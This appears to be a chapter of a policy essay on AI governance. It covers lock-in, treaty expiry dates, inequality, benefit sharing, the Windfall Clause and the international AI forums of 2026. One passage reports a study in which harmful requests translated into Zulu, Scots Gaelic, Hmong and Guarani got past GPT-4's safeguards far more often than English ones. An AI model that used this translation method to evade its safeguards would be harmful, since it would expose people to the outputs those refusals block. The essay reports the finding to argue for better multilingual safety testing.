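The first step is to store the goals without errors. Suppose three computers hold the same text, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of corrupting it, and once a year they restore any damaged copy from the majority. The text is at risk only if at least two copies fail in the same year, but the chance of that happening over a million years is 95%. With seven copies, at least four would have to fail in the same year, and the chance over a million years is only about 1 in 29,000. Digital storage could be extremely durable if the copies fail independently, but a design flaw shared by all seven could destroy the text at once.

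The meaning of a text can change even if its wording is perfectly preserved. Judges have read new meanings into parts of the US Constitution whose wording has stayed the same for over two centuries. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing AI systems or simulated people that understood the original intention, and restarting them from the same saved state to settle disputes. Nobody yet knows how to simulate a person or give an AI system exactly the intended goals.

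Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much of the missing detail, but the political assumption that an institution would hold most of the world's power is still hard to assess, because that institution would first have to defeat its rivals or persuade them to join.

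Tokugawa Japan shows how outside rivals can end a stable order. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how its government largely eliminated firearms and a social order dominated by samurai lasted for over 200 years, though historians dispute how completely guns disappeared. The order ended after 1853, when the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to adopt foreign weapons and institutions. A worldwide order would have no outside rivals to force such a change.

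A lock-in could be a disaster even if it lasted far less than a million years. If AI monitoring kept one group in power for 200 years, that group's rule would outlast everyone now alive, and this scenario depends on much weaker assumptions than those in the table.

### Preventing catastrophe without fixing the ranking

The Tokugawa order also gave Japan a long peace after more than a century of civil war. It combined protection from war with a fixed hereditary ranking, but protection from war doesn't require such a ranking. A rule against private armies can prevent civil war without determining which families will be rich in 200 years.

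To judge whether a rule preserves the existing order, it is useful to ask whether a country or company that is now behind could become the leader without breaking it. Japan could not have done so under the fixed ratio of the Washington Naval Treaty, however much its economy grew. A newcomer could overtake the leader under a rule that every developer must pass the same safety tests before training a larger model. It might still struggle to pay for the tests, but a subsidy can solve that problem.

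Some dangers make it difficult to separate safety from preserving the existing order. If every new holder of a weapon adds to the risk of war, preventing catastrophe means keeping the number of holders small, and the present holders will want to be among them. The inequality between holders and non-holders is then part of the safety measure, and its designers may only be able to limit how long that inequality lasts.

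### Expiry dates, reviews and amendments

An expiry date forces those who benefit from an arrangement to win support for it again, though this often achieves little. After September 2001, the US Congress set 16 of the government's new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But when one of the other two came up for renewal in 2015, the public had learned that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

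A drawback of an expiry date is that people trust a temporary arrangement less. Olson (1993) makes a similar point about dictators in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A secure dictator benefits from keeping the peace and letting people prosper because he can tax them for years, while one who expects to fall soon has more reason to seize whatever he can.

For a treaty, let restraint be worth *b* a year to each country, and let breaking out first be worth a single gain of *D*. If the treaty has a chance *q* of lapsing each year, a country can expect it to last about 1/*q* years, so it has reason to comply if

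$$\frac{b}{q} > D$$

Suppose breaking out of a treaty is worth as much to a country as the benefits of ten years of restraint. If the treaty has a 5% chance of lapsing each year, the country expects 20 more years of benefits and will comply. At 20%, it expects only five and will break out. A fixed end date eventually creates the same problem. Under a 25-year treaty, each country has reason to break out once fewer than ten years remain, and rivals who expect this may start preparing even earlier.

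The Washington treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a country had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its engineers had already begun designing the battleship Yamato, at nearly twice the treaty's size limit for a single ship. The unequal ratio was one reason Japan wanted to leave, so a permanent treaty on the same terms might have collapsed too.

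Scheduled reviews are less risky because the rule stays in force if the parties disagree, but this also gives dissatisfied countries less leverage, as the NPT's members found after they extended it indefinitely. Reviews also favour whoever is organised enough to attend them. If Olson is right, the licensed companies will send lawyers to every session, while most of the public will not notice the reviews. Paying for independent experts to represent consumers and small countries would help correct this.

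Amendment rules determine who can block a change. Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. The new limit then binds every party without further ratification. This let governments bring deadlines forward as substitutes improved. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

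An AI treaty could make its inspections and its ban on untested training runs permanent, but let its list of licensed developers lapse every five years. If the parties couldn't agree on a new list, any developer that passed the safety tests could get a licence. Nobody could escape the safety rules by blocking renewal, and the existing licence holders would have to offer the others something to keep their position. This would suit dangers that testing can control, but not dangers that grow with every additional developer.

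An expiry date is also useless if the party whose privileges expire has become strong enough to ignore it, for instance because AI means it no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. The first review therefore has to happen while others can still enforce its result. With AI improving this fast, even five years may be too long to wait.

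## What happens to inequality without safety measures

A world without safety measures would have its own inequalities. A disaster could hit poor people hardest, and a few companies could come to dominate AI even without regulation. A critic who leaves these out of the baseline will blame safety measures for inequality that would have arisen anyway.

### Epidemics since 2003

The Black Death reduced inequality among its survivors, but recent epidemics seem to have increased it. In *Will COVID-19 Have Long-Lasting Effects on Inequality?*, Furceri, Loungani and colleagues (2022) used data on 177 countries from 1960 to 2019 to study five outbreaks: SARS (2003), H1N1 swine flu (2009), MERS (2012), Ebola (2014) and Zika (2016). Their main measure was the Gini index of income after taxes and transfers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

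Their method, called local projections, runs a separate regression for each year after an outbreak:

$$G_{i,t+k} = \alpha_i^k + \gamma_t^k + \beta^k D_{i,t} + \theta^k X_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t+k}$$

Here $G_{i,t+k}$ is the Gini index of country $i$, measured $k$ years after year $t$. $D$ is 1 if an outbreak hit the country in year $t$ and 0 otherwise. The terms $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ account for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, respectively. $X$ contains the country's inequality and outbreaks in the two previous years, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The effect of an outbreak after $k$ years is $\beta^k$.

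After five years the Gini index was about 0.4 points higher, a rise of 1.1%. The index moves slowly, and a typical recession raised it by only about 0.05 points. Employment fell by more than 5% among people with only a basic education and hardly changed among everyone else.

The estimate has weaknesses. H1N1 accounts for 149 of the 225 cases, and it reached so many countries in one year that few remained for comparison. An effect eight times that of a recession also seems large for outbreaks that, on average, infected roughly one person in a thousand or fewer. But when the researchers assigned outbreak dates at random, the effect disappeared, so it is probably not due to chance.

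How much inequality rises after an epidemic seems to depend heavily on government policy. *The Rise in Inequality after Pandemics* (2021) reports that inequality rose three times as much where extreme austerity followed an epidemic as where governments spent more generously. Some of the governments that cut spending may already have been in worse trouble, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference.

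Inequality didn't rise in most countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic, although Furceri and colleagues had expected the pandemic to raise it more than the earlier outbreaks had. Bruegel's *Income inequality hardly changed during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) covers 84 countries and finds that inequality before taxes and transfers rose in only 23 of them in 2020. After taxes and transfers, it fell in 43. In the United States, the Gini index rose by 1.0 point before taxes and transfers but fell by 1.1 points after them, and Brazil's figures were similar. Colombia's index rose by 1.1 points on both measures, so taxes and transfers did nothing to offset the increase.

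The gap between countries is more disputed. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Global Inequality and Poverty* (Mahler, Yonzan and Lakner, 2022) estimated that the pandemic raised the global Gini index by 0.7 points and pushed 90 million more people into extreme poverty, mainly because average incomes fell more in poorer countries. It compared 2020 with forecasts for that year. The rise from 2019 was 0.5 points, and the other 0.2 was a forecast improvement that did not happen. Bruegel, using later data, found almost no change from 2019. The size of the effect remains uncertain because India drove the increase in the earlier estimate but had no household survey for 2020.

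Covid-19 is also an imperfect example of a world without safety measures, since governments closed businesses to slow the virus, and those closures caused some of the lost income. Without restrictions, fewer people might have lost their jobs, but more would have caught the disease, and the poor would probably again have been worst affected. According to research that Furceri and colleagues cite, 62% of tests in New York City's poorest postal districts were positive, compared with 35% in the richest.

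### Famine after a nuclear war

Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. Modellers have simulated how the resulting cooling would affect crops and fisheries, and estimated how much food each country would have in the second year, after its stores ran out. The figures below assume that international food trade stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They leave out local damage to farming from the bombs.

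| War | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 | Change in US food calories | Change in Indian food calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | +71% | −1% |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | −33% | +3% |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | −99% | −65% |

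In the smaller war, the United States would have more food than before, because it would keep the grain it now exports and feed less of it to animals. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imports would be among the first to starve. The world would still have enough food for everyone if it were shared equally, so the famine would come mainly from the loss of trade. Even with normal harvests, a complete halt to trade would leave about 5% of the world's people without enough food.

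In the largest war, the cooling itself would hurt rich northern countries more than tropical ones, because northern growing seasons are already short. Nearly every country would face mass starvation, with Australia and New Zealand the main exceptions. So although a smaller catastrophe that disrupts trade would probably hit the poor hardest, a very large one could destroy rich countries first.

Governments do restrict exports when food is short, though a total halt to trade is a severe assumption. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the number of countries with such restrictions rose from 3 to 26, according to *Impacts of the Russia-Ukraine War on Global Food Security*. In *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modeled the trade network and found that many countries could lose 50–100% of their food imports if a nuclear war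 dimmed the sun. But *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites research suggesting that continued trade, food aid and rapid changes in farming could prevent many, and perhaps all, of the famine deaths.

The amount of soot is uncertain too. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that every step adds uncertainty, from the number of bombs to how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Scientists also disagree, partly along institutional lines. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* says that researchers inside the American nuclear weapons complex have played down independent scientists' findings. The death tolls in the table are rough, but the danger to food importers depends less on the exact amount of soot than on whether exporters keep selling.

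### Why poorer people have less protection

If food prices double, a household that spends 10% of its income on food will need 20% to eat as before, while one that spends 60% will need 120%. The second household probably has few savings to cover the gap. Insurance doesn't help much either when a disaster hits everyone at once, because the insurer may fail too.

The remaining source of help is the state. In 2020 the US government sent $1,200 to each American who earned up to $75,000. That is more than a person at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day lives on in a year (about $1,100). A government with many citizens this poor can't raise similar sums from taxes, and it may be unable to borrow them during a worldwide crisis. Mahler and colleagues likewise expected emergency transfers to have done more in wealthier countries.

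### AI markets without safety rules

Even without safety rules, large AI companies have a cost advantage over small ones. Training a model, like writing a safety report on it, costs the same however many users it has, so a company with more users pays less per user. If training costs $2 billion a year and running the model costs $20 per user, a company with 100 million users spends $40 on each of them, and a company with 10 million spends $220. The larger company can charge $50 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose money at that price.

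Users also supply data that help improve the next model, and profits help pay for it. Tech Policy Press' *AI, inequality and democratic backsliding* adds that leading companies could use their position to buy potential competitors. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that distance doesn't protect local rivals, since a developer can sell worldwide over the internet. If most industries come to need AI as they now need electricity, the few companies that supply it will have power over all of them.

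The largest American technology companies increased their share of the world's AI compute in 2024 and 2025, when few safety laws for frontier models were in force. US chip controls may have contributed by restricting Chinese buyers, but they can't explain why the largest American companies gained share over smaller American ones. Carvalho accepts that lasting concentration depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leaders, so cheap and capable open-weight models could prevent such concentration.

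AI may also lower the value of labour. An employer has no reason to pay someone more for a task than an equally good AI system would cost. If AI can do an hour of a person's work for $32 and the price halves every year, the most that person can earn for that hour falls to $4 after three years. People could still earn good wages from tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks might become more valuable. But if few such tasks remain, income will go mainly to the owners of AI, as Korinek fears.

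Carvalho describes a worst case that he considers unlikely. Rich people have so far needed workers to run their businesses and soldiers to defend their countries, which gave them a reason to support public schools and welfare. If machines can do both jobs, the rich would lose that reason and have little incentive to pay for a universal basic income.

Great fortunes are already growing very quickly. *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026) quotes a passage in which the economist Gabriel Zucman tells Jennifer Harris of the New York Times that 19 households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years. That is an average of about $95 billion each. Much of this wealth is presumably in shares, which could lose value, and the figure doesn't separate AI gains from other gains.

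### The effect on democracy

*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) argues that high income inequality gives rich people more influence over politics and feeds corruption and populism. These effects weaken democracy and make it less able to pass taxes and other policies that would reduce inequality, so inequality grows further. Bell and Korinek think this cycle could speed up suddenly if AI displaced many workers at once.

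*AI’s Economic Peril* (2023), the Journal of Democracy article on which their summary is based, describes the result as a multiplier. Suppose each extra point of inequality weakens democracy enough to add a further $f$ points. An initial shock of size $S$ then grows to

$$S(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-f}$$

If $f$ is 0.5, the final increase is twice the original shock. If it is 0.8, the increase is five times the shock, and at 1 or above, the increase never levels off. Nobody has measured $f$ for AI, and it surely varies between countries. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), a more recent essay in the same journal, also warns that growing concentration of wealth and power could leave only "the façade of democracy".

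The economist David Autor is more hopeful. GeekWire's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* summarises his argument that AI could let people without elite qualifications do expert work, which would rebuild the middle of the labour market. When a large American company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, their productivity rose by 15% on average, and most of the gain went to the newest and least skilled workers.

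This is good evidence that AI can narrow performance gaps among people who do the same job. It doesn't show whether the workers were paid for their extra output, or what would happen if the assistant could replace them. Both views could be right at different times, with AI helping less skilled workers at first and replacing them later.

Bell and Korinek's remedies include stronger unions, antitrust enforcement and taxes that don't favour machines over workers. None of these is a safety measure, and a country that dropped every AI safety rule would still need all of them.

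### Races between states

Governments can also centralise AI because they fear losing to a rival. Suppose secrecy sets a country back 5 units a year in lost scientific exchange and public scrutiny, and losing the race would set it back 100. If secrecy lowers the rival's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, its expected benefit is 10 units, so the government chooses it. The rival makes the same choice for the same reason. Their advantages cancel out, and each country is 5 units worse off than if both had stayed open.

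In the Manhattan Project, the United States built the atomic bomb in secret because it feared that Germany would get one first. No safety regime required the secrecy. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned the full details only after he became president in April 1945, and very few members of Congress knew what they were funding.

Carvalho describes how something similar could happen with AI. Governments that want growth and fear their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. As the systems become more important to national security, the state draws the companies into its security apparatus, until a small group of officials and executives controls a large part of the economy. Safety rules play no part in this sequence, and the lack of rules helps start it.

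Even without a central AI project, a race is therefore likely to create some of the power that critics expect from one. A safety measure that both sides can verify could reduce that power, because each side would have less reason to hide its work. A one-sided measure, such as denying chips to a rival, could make the fear worse.

### Three cases compared

| Case | Rich country | Poor country | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
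|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | Early gains from AI, full risk, money to soften a disaster | Later gains, full risk, little money to soften a disaster | Unequal means to respond, from Covid-19 | The size of AI's gains and risks |
| Measures without compensation | Lower risk at a modest cost | Lower risk, but delayed or refused access | Loss of access, from banking | The cost of the same loss for AI |
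| Measures with compensation | Lower risk at a slightly higher cost | Lower risk at little cost | Payment for costs, from the ozone fund | Whether rich countries would pay for AI |

The ranking of the three cases depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the rich country has ten times the income of the poor one and the same population. A catastrophe would cost the rich country 40% of its income and the poor one 60%. Safety measures remove three-quarters of the risk but cost the rich country 1% of its income and the poor one 3%. Fully compensating the poor country for the cost of the measures would cost the rich one another 0.3%. The next table shows each country's expected loss as a percentage of its own income.

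| Chance of catastrophe without measures | No measures (rich / poor) | Measures without compensation (rich / poor) | Measures with compensation (rich / poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 3.3 | 1.5 / 0.3 |
| 5% | 2.0 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 3.8 | 1.8 / 0.8 |
| 20% | 8.0 / 12.0 | 3.0 / 6.0 | 3.3 / 3.0 |

Without compensation, the measures benefit the rich country if the chance of catastrophe is above 3.3%, but they benefit the poor country only if it is above 6.7%. Between these figures, the critics are right that the measures protect the rich at the expense of the poor. Above about 13%, even uncompensated measures leave a smaller gap between the two countries, relative to their incomes, than having no measures would.

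These thresholds depend on which country would suffer more. If the rich country lost 60% in the catastrophe and the poor one 40%, as might happen in a very large nuclear war, the poor country would gain from uncompensated measures only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 10%. The measures would also widen the relative gap at any probability, because they would prevent a disaster that hurt the rich country more.

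With compensation, the result depends much less on the size of the risk. In the original example, the poor country gains from compensated measures however small the risk is, and the rich country gains if the risk is above 4.3%, compared with 3.3% without compensation. The two governments could therefore agree on the measures even if they disagreed about the size of the risk, as long as both thought it was above 4.3%. But the payment covers only lost income, and the poor country would still depend on others' decisions about the technology.

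## Sharing AI's benefits and the say over its rules

Compensation can make a safety measure worthwhile for a poor country, but its form matters as well as its size. A cash payment, a subscription to an AI service and a shipment of chips might cost the same, but they leave the recipient with different amounts of independence and create different dangers. Benefit sharing means passing part of a technology's gains, or access to it, to people who don't control it. The ozone fund did this with money, and the influenza framework does it partly with vaccines.

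### Forms of benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The table divides these further.

| What the recipient gets | What it allows | Effect on risk | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything, including clinics and roads | Little direct effect | Only future payments |
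| A finished service, such as a crop-disease app | One task | Low, since the tool does little else | Yes, if it runs on the provider's servers |
| Online access to a general model | Many tasks and new products | Some misuse, which the provider can watch for and block | Yes, within hours |
| A copy of the model itself | Many tasks, and changes to the model | Misuse that the provider can neither see nor undo | No |
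| Compute | Running and training models | Depends on what the users train | Yes if rented, rarely if delivered |
| Training and technical knowledge | Building AI at home | More developers, who may compete by cutting tests | No |

Money is the most flexible way to share AI's benefits, since a recipient government can spend it on vaccines if it needs them more than AI. But raising the money is politically difficult. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, and a new fund would need contributions from many of the same governments.

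AI services and models help only people who can get online and afford them. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average yearly income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though some customers elsewhere would disguise their location to get the lower price.

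Compute and training let a country build AI systems for its own languages and crops, but chips are of little use without engineers, data and reliable electricity. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues more broadly that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go far beyond access.

Sharing also affects how hard countries race. Suppose a country that is behind values winning at 100 and would have to spend 10 on the race. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects to gain 10 from racing, so it would do better to accept a guaranteed payment of 15 for staying out. If the leader also shares technology that raises the chance to 40%, the expected gain rises to 30 and a payment of 15 is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues report that sharing technology has this effect in some models of AI competition. Money and finished services are therefore safer to share with a rival than chips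 and training methods.

Markets will spread some of AI's benefits without deliberate sharing. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models such as Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in total. But restricting access stops the best models from spreading this way, so the case for deliberate sharing is strongest where a safety measure has blocked the market.

### Access in exchange for safety duties

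*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that many international agreements look more like deals than gifts. Under an AI treaty modelled on the NPT, countries would accept safety duties in return for access to the leading countries' models, which would serve the same purpose as the IAEA's technical cooperation. Without that access, a country with a small AI industry might see little reason to accept rules that could keep that industry small.

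Either side can abuse the bargain. If the provider hands over all the benefits at the start, the recipient can keep them and ignore its duties. If the provider can withdraw access at will, it can keep adding demands unrelated to safety.

Suppose access is worth $300 million a year to a country and the duties cost it $100 million. At first, the country would leave if a new demand cost it more than $200 million a year. Five years later its hospitals and tax offices depend on the system, and losing it suddenly would cause $1 billion of disruption. Leaving would now cost $1.2 billion in the first year, so the provider could demand concessions worth nearly that much, such as mining rights or support in a UN vote.

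Dennis and colleagues warn that dependence could give the leading states this kind of power. A government that foresees this may refuse the bargain and build its own AI, which the bargain was meant to prevent. The fear is realistic, since the American order of June 2026 simultaneously cut off every foreign user of two models.

A better agreement would let the provider withdraw access only if an independent body found a breach of the safety duties. It could also require a year's notice except in an emergency. If the notice cut the disruption to $200 million, the most the provider could demand would fall from $1.2 billion to $400 million. Another safeguard is to give a copy of the model to a licensed organisation in the recipient's country, an option that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes. This would make the model harder to switch off from abroad, but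 every extra copy is another target for thieves.

Some offers of access aren't really benefits. A leading country could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient would be giving something up for access it would have had without the restriction. If the restriction has a genuine safety purpose, the recipient may still gain from the protection, but the access shouldn't count as a gift.

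### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also promise money before they know how much they will earn. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract under which a company gives away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. The contract measures pre-tax profits as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

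| Part of the company's profits, as % of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

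$$(0.1 \times 0) + (0.9 \times 0.01) + (1 \times 0.20) = 0.209$$

The payment is 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10.5% of the company's profits. With gross world product at $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level, the company would make $2.4 trillion in profit and give away about $250 billion, or about $30 for every person on Earth.

No company has come close to such profits. When O'Keefe and colleagues were writing, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since joined it, with a profit of about $130 billion after tax in 2025, but it would owe only a few hundred million dollars under this schedule. These small early payments would give a company and the recipients practice, and make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

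A company might sign to please its staff and customers or to reduce pressure for higher taxes. The expected cost is also low while a windfall looks unlikely. If the chance of owing $250 billion in a given year is one in a thousand, the expected payment is $250 million, but at one in ten it is $25 billion. Companies are therefore likely to become less willing to sign as AI becomes more profitable.

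A company that owed $250 billion a year would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so that moving profits between them wouldn't reduce the payment. Selling the AI wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit. I think a bigger loophole would be for staff and investors to leave early and start a new company that had never signed the contract.

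Investors might also prefer companies that had made no such promise. Even a contract with no loopholes depends on courts that can enforce it against a company that would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court.

No major AI developer has publicly adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and any excess would have gone to its non-profit parent. According to Dennis and colleagues, no other company in the AI supply chain had to give away profits above a threshold at the start of 2025.

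OpenAI dropped the cap when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they allowed the change, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. If profits reached 2% of gross world product, a stake of that size would earn more than the Windfall Clause would pay. But new investors can dilute the stake, and the foundation has no duty to spend the money in poor countries.

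Other promises are for fixed sums. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme for American communities. The total is about a seven-hundredth of the payment in the example above, and it won't grow if the company's profits do.

The Windfall Clause also acts late. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that it takes effect only once AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. By then, the company may have gained political power that no donation would take away. However, O'Keefe and colleagues did not mean the clause to work alone. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies and paid the dividends to people worldwide would start sharing AI's profits much earlier, though some government would have to pay for the shares.

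### Public computing and training in 2026

Most existing schemes share compute within one country or region. The United States, the EU and Japan all give researchers access to public machines. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends expanding such facilities, with explicit mandates to serve developing countries, clear rules on who qualifies and independent review. Without such mandates, public computing may help researchers in rich countries catch up with companies while researchers in poor countries fall further behind both.

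India has the largest public computing scheme of any poorer country. Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies can rent the roughly 38,000 processors on the government's portal for about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour each. Running 100 of them for a month would cost a start-up about $50,000.

If all 38,000 chips were recent Nvidia models, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about 11 weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's frontier rules. But some are older, they are spread across several companies' data centres, and many users share them. The scheme is therefore better suited to adapting existing models and training smaller ones. It also depends on foreign chips and does not help start-ups in countries such as Malawi.

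Most international help is training. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That averages fewer than 50 places per country across more than 100 countries. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions, and that Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for the same purpose. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests raising money through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Unlike the ozone fund, none of these proposals yet gives poor countries a claim to a fixed amount.

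### Harms that safety tests miss

Sharing AI's benefits, even generously, does not give the recipients a say in what counts as safe. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system among particular people. For example, a credit-scoring system may reject street traders because they have no formal records, or a welfare system may cut off a family that has no way to appeal.

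A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still harm people who use it in languages other than English. Orembo cites cases from the UN scientific panel's report in which AI systems translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A laboratory that tests only in English would miss such errors. Requiring developers to publish their test results would also do little in a country without a regulator or a press able to act on them.

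Safeguards against deliberate misuse have the same weakness. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the requests got a harmful answer in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded with 79% of them in at least one of those languages.

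Developers have improved their safeguards since GPT-4, so these percentages don't describe current systems. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in 2026 that the gap between languages persists. The gap endangers English speakers too, because attackers anywhere can exploit it with a translation tool.

An average safety score can hide weak protection in some languages. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in English but only 50% in Hausa, and 98% of the test requests are in English and the rest in Hausa, it scores 98% overall. A standard that required 95% in every language would expose the failure, but it would also make small languages more expensive to serve, and a developer might respond by dropping Hausa. Publicly funded tests would reduce that risk.

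Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. It could write tests in African languages and gather reports from local organisations, which often notice harm before officials do. A safety institute in London is poorly placed to find out how a Kenyan lender treats street traders, though it can check on behalf of the whole world whether models help people make biological weapons. The regional institute wouldn't replace research on model risks, because those risks could hurt Africans as badly as anyone.

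### The forums of 2026

Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes disagreement among governments, particularly between rich and poor countries, about which dangers matter. The forum where they discuss these dangers therefore affects the result. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

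| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts acting in a personal capacity | The experts write joint reports | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Voting rules absent from press reports of its founding | None reported |
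| New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | A text that each may endorse | None, since it is voluntary |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024 | Technical cooperation | Some members test models, if companies agree |

The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, will co-chair its next meeting, in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This gives small countries a real part in setting the agenda, but the result does not bind developers.

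The UN scientific panel has influence only if governments trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, but the United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and the founding members signed its agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that President Xi Jinping presented the organization as a response to the global South. Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* that the agreement promises "extensive consultation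 and joint contribution for shared benefit". The voting rules and who funds the budget will determine whether this gives Laos more influence than it would have elsewhere.

The New Delhi Declaration, from an AI summit in India in February 2026, supports wider access to AI. Both the United States and China endorsed it, but getting such broad agreement meant making it nonbinding.

The network of safety institutes has the fewest members, and Kenya was its only African founding member. The institutes have the closest contact with developers, and Britain's has tested models such as Mythos Preview. But even they depend on voluntary arrangements, so a company that dislikes their findings can stop cooperating.

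Countries without AI developers have more power as customers when they adopt the same safety standards. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year in one country, and meeting that country's standards would cost $20 million a year. The developer would leave. If ten such countries adopted the same standards, it would earn $50 million a year from them, and complying would be worthwhile.

At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested using markets in this way. He said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to access markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by then. But if only rich countries wrote the conditions, poorer ones would have to choose between adopting standards that ignore their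 problems and bargaining alone.

### Dangerous capability and slow decisions

The most serious objection to benefit sharing is that it could spread the ability to cause a catastrophe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that it may be difficult to spread the benefits of powerful general-purpose systems without also spreading the danger. Poor countries could suffer most. For a country that would lose 60% of its income in a catastrophe, a 1% income gain from sharing is not worthwhile if sharing also raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1.7 percentage points.

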